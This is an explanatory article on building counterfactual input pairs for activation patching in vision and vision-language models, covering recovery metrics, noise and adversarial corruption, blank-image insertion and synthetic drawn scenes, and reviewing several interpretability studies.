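# Building counterfactual input pairs for activation patching in image and video models

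## What activation patching needs from a pair of inputs

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability technique for finding which parts of a neural network carry a particular piece of information to its output. A researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in a known way, copies some of the model's internal values (its activations) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If copying a small set of activations is enough to turn the answer on one input into the answer on the other, those activations carried the information that differed between the inputs.

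Researchers developed activation patching on language models, where changing a word is enough to make a suitable pair of inputs. They have since applied it to models that classify images, answer questions about pictures or process video. For these models, the pair is often the hardest part of the experiment to get right, and it limits what a patching result can show.

### Three runs, two directions

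The usual illustration uses two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a capable language model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The model first processes the Eiffel Tower prompt while the researcher saves its activations. It then processes the Colosseum prompt to give a baseline. In the last run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one and lets the computation continue. If the model now answers "Paris", that place matters for producing the answer. Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is the source input, which supplies the activations, and the Colosseum prompt is the target input, which receives them. Together they form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that should differ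 only in the thing under study.

The places a patch can target depend on the model's architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split an input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. Attention heads, small units inside each layer, move information between positions. A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or something smaller, such as the output of a single attention head.

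In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts ending with "is in the city of" on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They copied the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" onto the last fragment of "Colosseum", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". They caution that the information may also be elsewhere in the model, and that the same site may not matter for another pair of prompts. Research experiments therefore test many layers, positions and pairs.

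Much of the literature calls the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted", where the clean input produces the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Activations can be copied in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, explains what each direction tests. Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one ("noising") tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that the patch replaces.

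Patching clean activations into a corrupted run and patching corrupted activations into a clean run are different experiments, as their toy case shows. Suppose that a component C switches on only when A and B are both on. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run does nothing because B is still off, and only a patch to C itself has an effect. Corrupting A, B or C in the clean run switches C off, so this experiment finds all three components. Now suppose that C needs only one of A and B. Restoring either one switches C on, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other keeps C on. Real models contain both arrangements. Some attention heads depend on earlier ones, and some act as backups for others. A null result in one direction is therefore only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter until someone has tested the other direction.

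### Logit difference and recovery

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference M is the score for one answer minus the score for its alternative. For the two landmarks, M = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), so M is positive when the model gives Paris a higher probability than Rome. M is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so at M = 3 Paris is about twenty times as likely as Rome.

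Recovery, R, expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the source run and the target run:

R = (M_patched − M_target) / (M_source − M_target)

If M is +3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −2 on the Colosseum prompt, and a patch brings the Colosseum run to +1, the patch closes 3 of the 5-point gap and R = 0.6. The patched output favors Paris, though less strongly than the output on the Eiffel Tower prompt. R is 0 when a patch has no effect and 1 when it closes the whole gap. It can also exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026), a study of how models read bar charts, reports R unclipped.

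The logit difference M cancels anything that raises both answers equally. A component that boosts every city name, for example, raises "Paris" and "Rome" together and leaves M unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric more than the alternatives, but they warn that M can rise either because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost. A patch that simply damages the model tends to flatten its preferences and pull M towards zero. In the example above, M = 0 corresponds to R = 0.4, so a patch that destroyed the model's ability to tell Paris from Rome, and restored nothing, would still score 0.4. Looking at the two logits separately guards against mistaking such damage for recovery.

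A model's fixed preference for certain outputs can also distort the comparison, though less obviously. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the small language model GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". "John" is the more common token, and a constant bias in the model shifts the comparison by about 1, when the whole logit difference is about 3. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results removes the bias. Zhang and Nanda did this with 145 pairs of factual prompts, using each prompt once as the source and once as the target.

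### Four conditions

Recovery measures a difference between two runs, so patching cannot detect anything that the two inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by pairing "The Colosseum is in" with different inputs. With "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", it finds the parts that register the language. If a pair differs only in "the city of" and "the country of", patching finds the parts that select which attribute to recall. Even small, sensible edits can trace different things. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the John and Mary task, patching missed at least two of the three attention heads known to copy the right name to the output. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

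For a pair to support a clear conclusion, it has to meet four conditions:

- The two inputs differ in one variable, the one under study.
- The model's answer changes with that variable.
- Both inputs resemble what the model was exposed to in training.
- Tokens at the same position in the two inputs correspond, so that a copied vector lands on a token with the same role.

Swapping one token for another of the same kind meets all four, or comes close, and leaves every other word unchanged. In a language model, each position draws only on earlier positions, so everything before the swapped word has identical activations in the two runs, as Nanda points out, and cannot contribute to the result. A single swap can still change several variables. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country, age and building material, and further pairs are needed to find out which of these a patched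 vector carries.

The answers "Paris" and "Rome" are distinct, so the model's answer will change between the two inputs if it knows both facts. If it does not, M_source and M_target come out nearly equal, the denominator of R approaches zero, and the ratio is meaningless. Researchers avoid this by filtering their examples. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), which computes recovery by the same formula in models that take images and text together, kept only examples on which the unpatched model gave the expected answer in both conditions. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models handle drug names, required the probability of the answer to differ by more than 0.1 between its two extreme prompts. After such filtering, the findings describe only the cases that the model handles as expected.

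Both landmark prompts are also ordinary English sentences. Zhang and Nanda prefer word swaps mainly for this reason. The common shortcut, adding random noise to the token vectors, produces inputs that no model was trained on.

Corresponding words in the two inputs usually need to occupy the same token positions. Swapping a single word can break this alignment, since many words span several tokens. "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If its replacement took three, every later word would shift by one position, and a vector copied from a later position would land on a different word. Zhang and Nanda therefore matched each pair in token length. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) alters each prompt by the smallest change that preserves its length, and *What's in a Name?* discarded misaligned prompts until 168 matched sets remained. Haklay,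 Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, loosen the requirement with a schema that marks stretches of text by their role, so that a two-token subject can correspond to a four-token one. For some tasks, researchers don't need to build pairs, because the benchmark MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), supplies a fixed counterfactual for every example.

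### Cutting an image into tokens

In 2024 researchers called for mechanistic interpretability to extend from language to vision, and software for this followed. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source toolkit that exposes the activations of more than 75 image and video transformers and includes tools for saving them, intervening on them and tracing circuits. It keeps the conventions of TransformerLens, a library for language models, so that people can switch between them. With tools like this, copying an activation between two images takes little more effort than copying one between two sentences, but the researcher still has to build the pair of images.

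*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which uses the transformer architecture from language models almost unchanged. It cuts the image into small squares, called image patches, and treats each one as a token. An image of H by W pixels cut into squares of side P gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel squares gives 14 rows of 14, or 196. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each of these squares (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) into a vector. The token is this vector plus a positional encoding, which marks the square's place in the image. Video transformers use blocks of pixels spanning several frames.

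The CLS token goes in front of the 196. It gathers information from all regions of the image and doesn't represent any particular one. A classifier at the end of the model uses only this token. Newer designs add more tokens that don't represent image regions. For example, *REDI* (2026) works with DINOv3, a vision model with four "register" tokens, which bring the total to 201.

Vision-language models pass image tokens to a language model, sometimes after merging neighbouring ones. In the chart study by Niu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received each chart as a 48 by 48 grid of tokens, each covering a 28 by 28 pixel square.

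### Why each condition becomes hard

In text, a researcher can change the input by swapping one token for another from a finite vocabulary. Joseph and colleagues note that image patches have no such vocabulary. The input is continuous, and no token stands for "cat" in the way that one or a few tokens stand for the word. Changing the cat into a dog means repainting a region. An object 100 pixels wide and 100 high spans seven or eight 16-pixel patches in each direction, so replacing it changes between 49 and 64 tokens, and those at its border also contain some background. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) pairs each of its altered images with one sentence asserting the same fact, and attributes the difference in how models handle the two to this asymmetry, since a sentence can state directly what an image has to depict in full.

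Repainting also changes more than the object. A dog and a cat differ in outline, shadow and fur texture, and they hide different parts of the sofa behind them. The model may respond to any of these differences. If it responds to texture, patching would locate the parts that handle texture, and the researcher would report them as the parts that handle species. A smaller edit has fewer side effects, but it may not change the model's answer, which leaves no gap for patching to recover. This trade-off seldom arises in text, because changing one word can reverse the answer without altering the rest of the sentence.

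Many vision models learn by comparing images with one another or with captions, and they output a vector rather than scores for named options. Joseph and colleagues observe that reading such outputs requires other tools, such as measuring similarity between vectors. Computing a logit difference for these models requires an added classifier or a set of captions to compare against, and the choice of readout becomes part of the experiment.

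Edited images can also stop resembling photographs. A pasted object may have a hard seam around it or light from the wrong side, and a model may react to the seam. Some studies add random noise to the image tokens instead of editing the image, as *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does, but the resulting input doesn't resemble a photograph at all.

Every 224-pixel image has the same 196 token positions, but the same position can hold different content in two images because each token is tied to a place in the grid. If the dog's head lies 16 pixels to the right of the cat's, the two heads occupy different tokens. If it lies 8 pixels to the right, no token in one image matches a token in the other. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of a vision transformer that counts shapes, Huang and Chang (2025) avoided this problem by drawing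 every shape to fill whole image patches exactly, which isn't possible with photographs.

Even if a pair is perfectly aligned at the input, the alignment does not last through the model. In a language model, an edit can't affect earlier tokens, but in a vision transformer it can affect every token, because attention connects them all from the first layer on. In one of Huang and Chang's pairs, the source image contained two shapes and the target contained only one of them. They copied the shared shape's token from the source to the target, though the pixels under it were identical in both images. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, so the token already carried information about the rest of the image. Copying the CLS token changed the count only in the final layers.

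Niu and colleagues found something similar in charts. They raised or lowered one bar by a single tick and then copied only the tokens over the part of the bar that had not changed. This still recovered 0.33 to 0.49 of the gap, depending on the model and on how they mapped regions to tokens, while copying the tokens over the changed part recovered 0.78 to 0.94. Some of the recovery from the unchanged part may come from their selection rule, which takes every token that overlaps a region and so can include tokens that straddle the edge. Some probably comes from the vision encoder mixing information between tokens before they were copied. Information may also end up in positions unrelated to its content. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes how vision transformers tend to store computations about the whole image in arbitrary image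 patches, which is why researchers add register tokens.

One response is to intervene on the full sequence of tokens, as *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) does, on the ground that visual information is spread over hundreds of them. This removes the need to decide which tokens hold the object. But in a standard transformer, replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer makes the rest of the computation identical to the source run. Recovery is then 1 at any layer for any pair, good or bad, so the patch can't show where the information is held.

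## Corrupting an image with noise, masks or adversarial changes

To avoid these difficulties, a researcher can damage an image instead of finding or making a second one. They can add noise, blank the image out, or alter its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The intact image usually serves as the source input and the damaged version as the target. Both have the same layout, so their tokens line up without further work. However, most kinds of damage remove many things at once, which makes it less clear how the two inputs differ.

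### From language models to image models

Meng and colleagues introduced noise corruption in 2022 to find where language models recall facts. As Zhang and Nanda describe it, the method adds Gaussian noise to the token vectors for the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which is enough to stop the model naming the tower's city. The researcher then copies in activations from the uncorrupted run to see which ones restore the answer.

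In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to BLIP, a vision-language model with a question encoder that draws on the image and a decoder that writes the answer. They tested 200 questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of colour questions correctly, but only 26% of location questions and 3% of counting questions. For each image, they drew noise centred on 1 and multiplied all 577 image vectors by it. They then restored one vector at a time, at a single layer and token position.

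Palit and colleagues needed enough noise to leave something to restore, but not so much that no single patch could restore anything. After trying levels from 0.1 to 30, they settled on 5. At that level, only patching the last of the question encoder's 12 layers or the last three decoder layers had much effect. They suggest that the image may not matter to the earlier layers, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that do carry some visual information. They also found that the effect of patching did not fall steadily as the noise increased, and say the role of the noise level is unclear. Swapping one landmark for another does not require choosing a noise level.

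In the same year, Zhang and Nanda gave reasons to distrust noise as a way of corrupting inputs to language models. They compared it with token replacement on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of five adjacent MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately). The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with token replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper result.

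Zhang and Nanda's test on the John and Mary task suggests why token replacement and noise give different results. On intact prompts, the heads that copy the right name to the output gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing a name preserved this pattern but switched the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer these name-copying heads, recovery was 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, though they call this evidence tentative. They keep noise as an alternative for cases where the tokens can't be aligned or have no close equivalents, and both problems often arise with photographs.

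### Tracing hallucinated objects

Researchers still use noise with vision-language models. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* studies why these models report objects that aren't in the image. It covers five models from four families and uses POPE-adversarial, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. The absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the photograph, so a model that relies on such associations will wrongly answer "yes".

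For each image and question, the source is the intact image and the target is a noisy copy. The researchers add Gaussian noise to every image token before the first layer of the language model, at three times the standard deviation of that image's own tokens. This brought accuracy down to about 50% in all five models, no better than guessing. They then restore the output of one component at a time, either the attention part or the MLP part of a single layer. The indirect effect of that component is

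IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

where Δ is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. Dividing by the total effect, Δ_clean − Δ_corrupt, gives the recovery R defined earlier.

The researchers ran this on 1,000 samples per model and compared each component's normalised effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on questions where it hallucinated. They kept components for which the difference was statistically significant and larger than 0.3 standard deviations. They call the components with larger effects on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway.

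| Model | Layers | Grounding components | Hallucination components | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 14 | 12 | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 32 | 18 | 30 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 40 | 11 | 20 | 15.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 21 | 6 | 12.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 29 | 16 | 13.4% |

In all five models, hallucination components were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and grounding components in the middle and later layers. The mean indirect effect of the grounding components was positive on correctly answered questions (+0.13 to +1.59) and negative on hallucinated ones (−1.08 to −0.07). The researchers conclude that on hallucinated questions these components come to encode the model's non-visual guess. But part of this sign change follows from the design. When a model hallucinates, its run on the intact image favours the wrong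 answer, so any component that helps restore that run will tend to push towards the wrong answer.

A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence because it used intact images instead of noised ones. The researchers scaled down the outputs of hallucination components and tested each model on 400 new samples. Hallucinations fell by between 40% (LLaVA) and 76% (Llama), while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. In LLaVA they scaled down only the ten strongest components, because suppressing all 30 reduced accuracy by nine points. Scaling down randomly chosen components produced no consistent reduction in hallucinations, and switching off the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance. The hallucination components therefore affect whether these models hallucinate, but it is still unknown what each one represents, because the noise removed shape, colour, texture and position together.

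### Noise compared with pairs of real images

Zhang and Nanda made this comparison with text, and two later studies made it with vision-language models. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP and LLaVA with Gaussian noise and with semantic image pairs, which differ in one labelled property. Only the last MLP layers had a large effect under noise, but middle layers also mattered with the image pairs. They take this as evidence that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of language models also find middle layers important. That agreement is suggestive, but neither result can be checked against an independent account of how BLIP answers questions, because nobody has one. The comparison does show that Palit and colleagues' late-layer finding may depend on their use of noise.

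In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name the object in an image. They copied the activations of the question's tokens, at every layer, from a run on one image into a run on another. If the model read the object's identity from those tokens, its answer should have switched to the source image's object. Instead, it kept naming the target image's object in all 200 pairs of drawn shapes and in 97% of 61 pairs of photographs. The identity seemed to pass directly from the image tokens to the final token, where the model produces its answer.

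They then used an image of uniform noise as the target and copied the same question tokens from a run on the original image. This time the model gave the right answer for all 400 drawn shapes and for 82% of 144 photographs. With a black image instead of noise, it was right for 92% of the photographs.

The question tokens held the object's identity, but the model used them only when the image tokens supplied no competing answer. This resembles the toy case in which C needs only one of A and B, so restoring either is enough. Salazar and colleagues conclude that patching into a corrupted input can reveal a fallback route that the model doesn't normally use. A large effect under noise shows that visual information can reach the answer through a component. Testing whether it usually does so requires a pair of informative images or an intervention on intact ones.

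Their results also show that a model can behave oddly on noise. In a task about a shape's position, the unpatched model's top prediction for the noise image was "now" in all 400 cases. After patching, it was "center" in 399, although every shape was at the top, bottom, left or right. Recovery, which they computed from the probability of the correct word, was only 0.08, but the correct word ranked first every time among the four permitted answers. The same patched runs could count as a near-total failure or a complete success, depending on the measure.

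Noise still has practical advantages. It works on any image, without a second photograph or labels for what has changed. The whole analysis in the hallucination study took under 24 hours per model on a single GPU. Noise is a reasonable first step for finding which layers or components can pass visual information to the answer, especially if a test on intact images follows. It can't show which visual variable a component carries, because a component carrying only colour and one carrying only shape could both score highly.

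Milder corruption, such as removing colour, can narrow this down. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project from MIT, used greyscale copies of 1,000 small photographs as patching targets for a 12-layer image classifier. The classifier often fails without colour, for example by labelling a deer as a cat. Restoring attention layers in groups of three had the most effect around the fourth layer and near the end of the network. Because the targets lack only colour, this result is more specific to colour than one from a noise experiment would be. But the classifier had been tuned on colour photographs, so some of the effect may arise because greyscale images are unfamiliar to it.

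### Inserting activations into a blank image

In the noise experiments, the target is a corrupted copy of the source. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain white image as the target instead. Its method, CAAP, maps the regions of an image that lead a vision transformer to assign it to a class such as "cat".

The researchers run the model on the photograph and the white image separately and save the activations from both runs. For each image patch, they take the photograph's activations for the 3 by 3 block of tokens centred on that patch, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network, and insert them at the same positions in the white image's run. The other image tokens keep their values from the white image. The CLS token gathers information from this mixture, and the resulting score for "cat" becomes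 the patch's score. The scores for all the patches form the map.

Izadi and colleagues designed CAAP as an alternative to editing pixels. They argue that deleting a region and measuring the drop in score underrates evidence that appears more than once. If either of a cat's ears is enough to identify it, deleting one changes little, so both look unimportant. Pasting a region into a blank or blurred image avoids this problem, but they object that it creates an input unlike anything in training and that the region's tokens can't absorb context from the rest of the photograph. CAAP copies activations from the full photograph, which already include that context.

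CAAP was compared with both kinds of pixel editing on 500 ImageNet photographs. One test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and tracks the class score, where a lower average means that the map found pixels the model relied on. For the image model CLIP-L/14, the average was 34 with CAAP, 44 with maps made by pasting regions into a blank image and 60 with maps made by deleting them. A second test starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. The results were close, with CAAP at 76, pasting at 75 and deleting at 72. CAAP did worse than pasting at locating the labelled object with DINOv2-L/14, where its highest-scoring point fell on the object in 41% of images, against 52% for pasting. Both pixel tests score the maps on partly blanked or blurred images, the kind of input that CAAP was meant to avoid.

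The choice of blank image (black, white, average-coloured or noisy) made little difference on the pixel tests. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that mixing activations from a photograph and a blank image still puts the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. Using activations that include context also makes the map harder to interpret. Huang and Chang found with drawn shapes that a token can carry information about other parts of an image. A high score therefore shows where the model holds evidence for "cat", which may not be where that evidence appears in the pixels. CAAP stops at two-thirds depth to limit this, because tokens in later layers absorb more of the background. Like adding noise, CAAP doesn't identify the feature that produced the score, which could be an ear, a fur pattern or an outline.

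### Adversarial images

Adversarial images test whether a smaller change makes a better pair. An attacker computes how each pixel affects a classifier's output, then shifts the pixels slightly to favour a chosen wrong label. The image looks the same to a person, but the classifier's answer changes.

In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu made such pairs from 256 ImageNet photographs for GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. The two images in each pair were perfectly aligned and almost identical in their pixels, but GoogLeNet classified 74% of the originals correctly and none of the altered copies. In one pair, it was 91% confident that the original showed a sombrero and virtually certain that the altered copy showed a magnetic compass.

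Rathi and Yu copied activations from the original image's run into the altered image's run, one filter at a time (they call each filter a neuron). For each image, they found one neuron whose recovery was about 0.20 above the average neuron's. The gap was wide, although the largest of thousands of effects will always be above average. In one example, the top neuron scored 0.208 and the mean was 0.002. Nearly all of these top neurons were late in the network.

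They found 184 different top neurons across the 256 images, although they had hoped to find one neuron, or a small group, that responds to adversarial changes in general. When they attacked a single photograph with 256 different wrong labels, they found 54, and when they attacked 256 photographs with the same wrong label, they found 87. The important neuron therefore depended on both the photograph and the label. The two images in such a pair differ by the pattern of pixel changes that the attack found, which need not correspond to "sombrero", "compass" or any other concept that a person could name. Patching can locate where this pattern takes effect in the network, but that doesn't explain how GoogLeNet recognises a sombrero.

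## Drawing synthetic images in which one thing changes

If a program draws both images, the researcher chooses the difference between them and can describe it in words, such as one more square or a bar that is one tick taller. The program also records which pixels belong to which object, so the researcher can easily work out which tokens to copy. It can also draw many pairs with little effort. *Getting to the Point* (2026), a study of counting in vision-language models, used 5,184 pairs, covering nine counts, 24 kinds of object and three layouts, with each image paired with images of the other eight counts. The main worry is that a model may process drawings differently from photographs.

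### Counting shapes that fill whole image patches

Huang and Chang fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify photographs, to count from 1 to 10 in very simple drawings. The model splits each image into patches 32 pixels square, which gives 49 patches at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels. Each object in the drawings was either a black square filling one patch or a black rectangle filling three patches in a row. They made 100 drawings for each count and held back a quarter for testing. The fine-tuned model counted perfectly on both the training and the test drawings.

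Every shape fills whole image patches, so each token position is either entirely black or entirely empty. Deleting a rectangle changes exactly three image patches and leaves every other pixel unchanged, so each token has an exact counterpart in the other image. An object can fill either one image patch or three, so the model can't count objects just by measuring the black area.

In the main pair, one drawing contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. The model answers "2" for the first and "1" for the second. Huang and Chang copied activations between the two runs one layer at a time, in six ways, and tracked the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1".

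| Activations copied | Source | Target | Count changes | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle's tokens | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Early layers |
| Empty tokens from the rectangle's place | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Early layers |
| Square's token | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| Square's token | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
| CLS token | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Final layers |
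| CLS token | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Final layers |

In the early layers, a token mostly describes the pixels under it, so inserting the rectangle's tokens adds an object and inserting empty ones removes it. In the middle layers, copying the square's token changes the count even though both drawings contain the square, because attention has moved some information about the rest of the drawing into that token. Copying the CLS token changes the count only in the final layers. Each result held whichever drawing the tokens were copied from.

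Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs with different counts, though they don't say how much the pairs varied. All 20 came from one trained model.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token, but the probes' accuracy did not match the effects of patching. In the middle layers, a probe on the CLS token was over 90% accurate, but copying that token had no effect. Probes on the shapes' tokens were much less accurate in those layers, even though copying those tokens could change the answer. In the final layers, the probes on the shapes' tokens also passed 90%, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect.

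Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation. In the middle layers, attention may still be writing information from the shapes' tokens into the CLS token, so a copied CLS vector soon takes on the target's count. By the final layers this transfer has stopped, so information in the shapes' tokens no longer reaches the classifier.

Probe results are especially easy to overinterpret on simple drawings. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting Circuits* that a probe can count simple synthetic objects with over 99% accuracy before a vision-language model has processed the input. Patching at least tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

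### Why separate patches need not add up

With more shapes, the results were harder to interpret. In one test, the source contained a rectangle and two squares, and the target contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), but never to 3. Copying the activations of both the rectangle and one square still gave 2. When the target lacked only the rectangle, copying both squares' activations restored the count to 3 at layers 6 to 9.

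The four-shape source had a rectangle and three squares, and again the target had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle raised the count to 2 at layers 6 to 8. Copying one square as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but the count fell to 2 at layer 8 and to 1 from layer 9 on. Copying the rectangle with any two of the squares never gave a count of 4.

If each token carried the source's total, copying one token should have been enough. Huang and Chang conclude that middle-layer tokens shift the answer towards the source's count but don't specify it accurately. However, every combination that fell short left out at least one square, which may explain part of the shortfall. Huang and Chang don't report copying all the shapes at once.

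Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general reason why such effects may not add up. If E(A) is the change in output from patching a set of activations A, then for two sets

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B)

where I(A, B) is the interaction, or how much the effect of one patch changes when the other is also in place. It vanishes if the later layers simply add the two contributions, but transformers contain many operations that don't. With three sets there is an interaction for each pair and another for all three together, and testing each set alone reveals none of them.

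Their example uses GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The model has 144 attention heads, and earlier work had identified 26 of them as the circuit for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt in which no name repeats. Replacing the 26 lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, replacing all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than when the 26 alone were replaced. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

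Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction between a single component and the rest of the model. The bound depends on how much the component's activations differ between the two inputs, how much the activations that bypass it differ, and the curvature of the later layers. Small edits therefore tend to give cleaner results. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of GPT-2's heads from patching in the two directions had a rank correlation of 0.996. With the prompt that repeats no name, the correlation was about 0.51.

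The counting results fit this account, since patching restored the full count when the target lacked one shape and fell short when it lacked two or three. But Huang and Chang report only the predicted counts for these larger cases, which aren't enough to calculate the interactions. A predicted count also changes only when one logit overtakes another, so effects can seem not to add up in the counts even when they do in the logits.

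In at least some tasks, the effects of removing objects add up exactly. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing the visual representations of three black stones with background noise lowered a model's count by three every time. Similarly, in the early layers of Huang and Chang's model, removing a shape's tokens removed that shape from the count.

### Moving objects in a drawn scene

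Image pairs for counting differ in what the picture contains. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) instead kept the objects the same and changed their order to study how models tie objects to locations. They wanted to know whether the vision encoder, which turns pixels into image tokens, or the language model computes that order.

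Their program draws three objects of equal size, evenly spaced in a row or column. The objects are coloured squares, coloured shapes or small pictures of things such as an apple or a key. For example, given a row of red, green and blue squares, the model has to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one. For most models they used 100 pairs per setting and direction, keeping only pairs where the model answered correctly for both inputs.

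The second image reverses the row to blue, green, red. Cui and colleagues copied the red square's tokens from the right of the second image to the left of the first, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the second to the right of the first. Each position in the first image therefore kept its colour but received tokens from the opposite side. If the tokens carry information about their original position, the model should now treat the blue square as the one on the left and answer "blue" instead of "red".

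Qwen2-VL-7B represented the image as a 12 by 12 grid of tokens, with each square taking up a 2 by 2 block. Copying only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. When Cui and colleagues also copied the strip of background in line with each square, the answer switched, both for the tokens entering the language model and at its layers up to about 24 of 28. They conclude that the vision encoder supplies most of the information about order and spreads it into the background.

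The strips contain far more tokens than the squares, which may explain part of the difference. Each strip was four tokens wide, so if they ran the full height of the image, the two strips would hold 96 of its 144 tokens, compared with 8 for the two squares. The strips for Gemma-3-4b were only as wide as the objects, three of 16 columns, and they also changed the answer when the objects were in a row.

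To see what the language model could do by itself, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square drawn alone in the middle of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on squares fell from 100% to 60% (chance is 33%). Copying only the squares' tokens now changed the answer at layers 11 to 20. They call this a backup mechanism. Finding it in such an artificial input doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it, and the same is true of the fallback route that appears when the target is noise.

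The layers at which patching worked also differed between models. In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only at layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which suggests that the language model computes the order itself. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the tokens that enter the language model had no effect, but changing those at layer 1 did. This model also feeds information from inside its vision encoder into the early layers of the language model, so a patch at the input misses some of the image information.

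Even in these drawings, moving a square from left to right changes two kinds of position: its coordinates and its place in the order. To separate them, Cui and colleagues shifted the whole row so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one image and the leftmost in another. When they patched the vision encoder's output, the model gave substantial probability to both the answer based on coordinates and the one based on order. The encoder seems to represent both, which the original pair could not have shown.

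Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, ran a similar test on drawn scenes with two or three objects. Their second image swapped the two objects in the question and left any third object in place. They kept a pair if the model favoured the right answer on both images and the logit difference changed by at least 0.25 between the two runs. Copying all the image tokens restored the source's answer almost completely. Copying the rows or columns containing the objects restored less of it, and copying only the tokens inside the objects' outlines restored the least.

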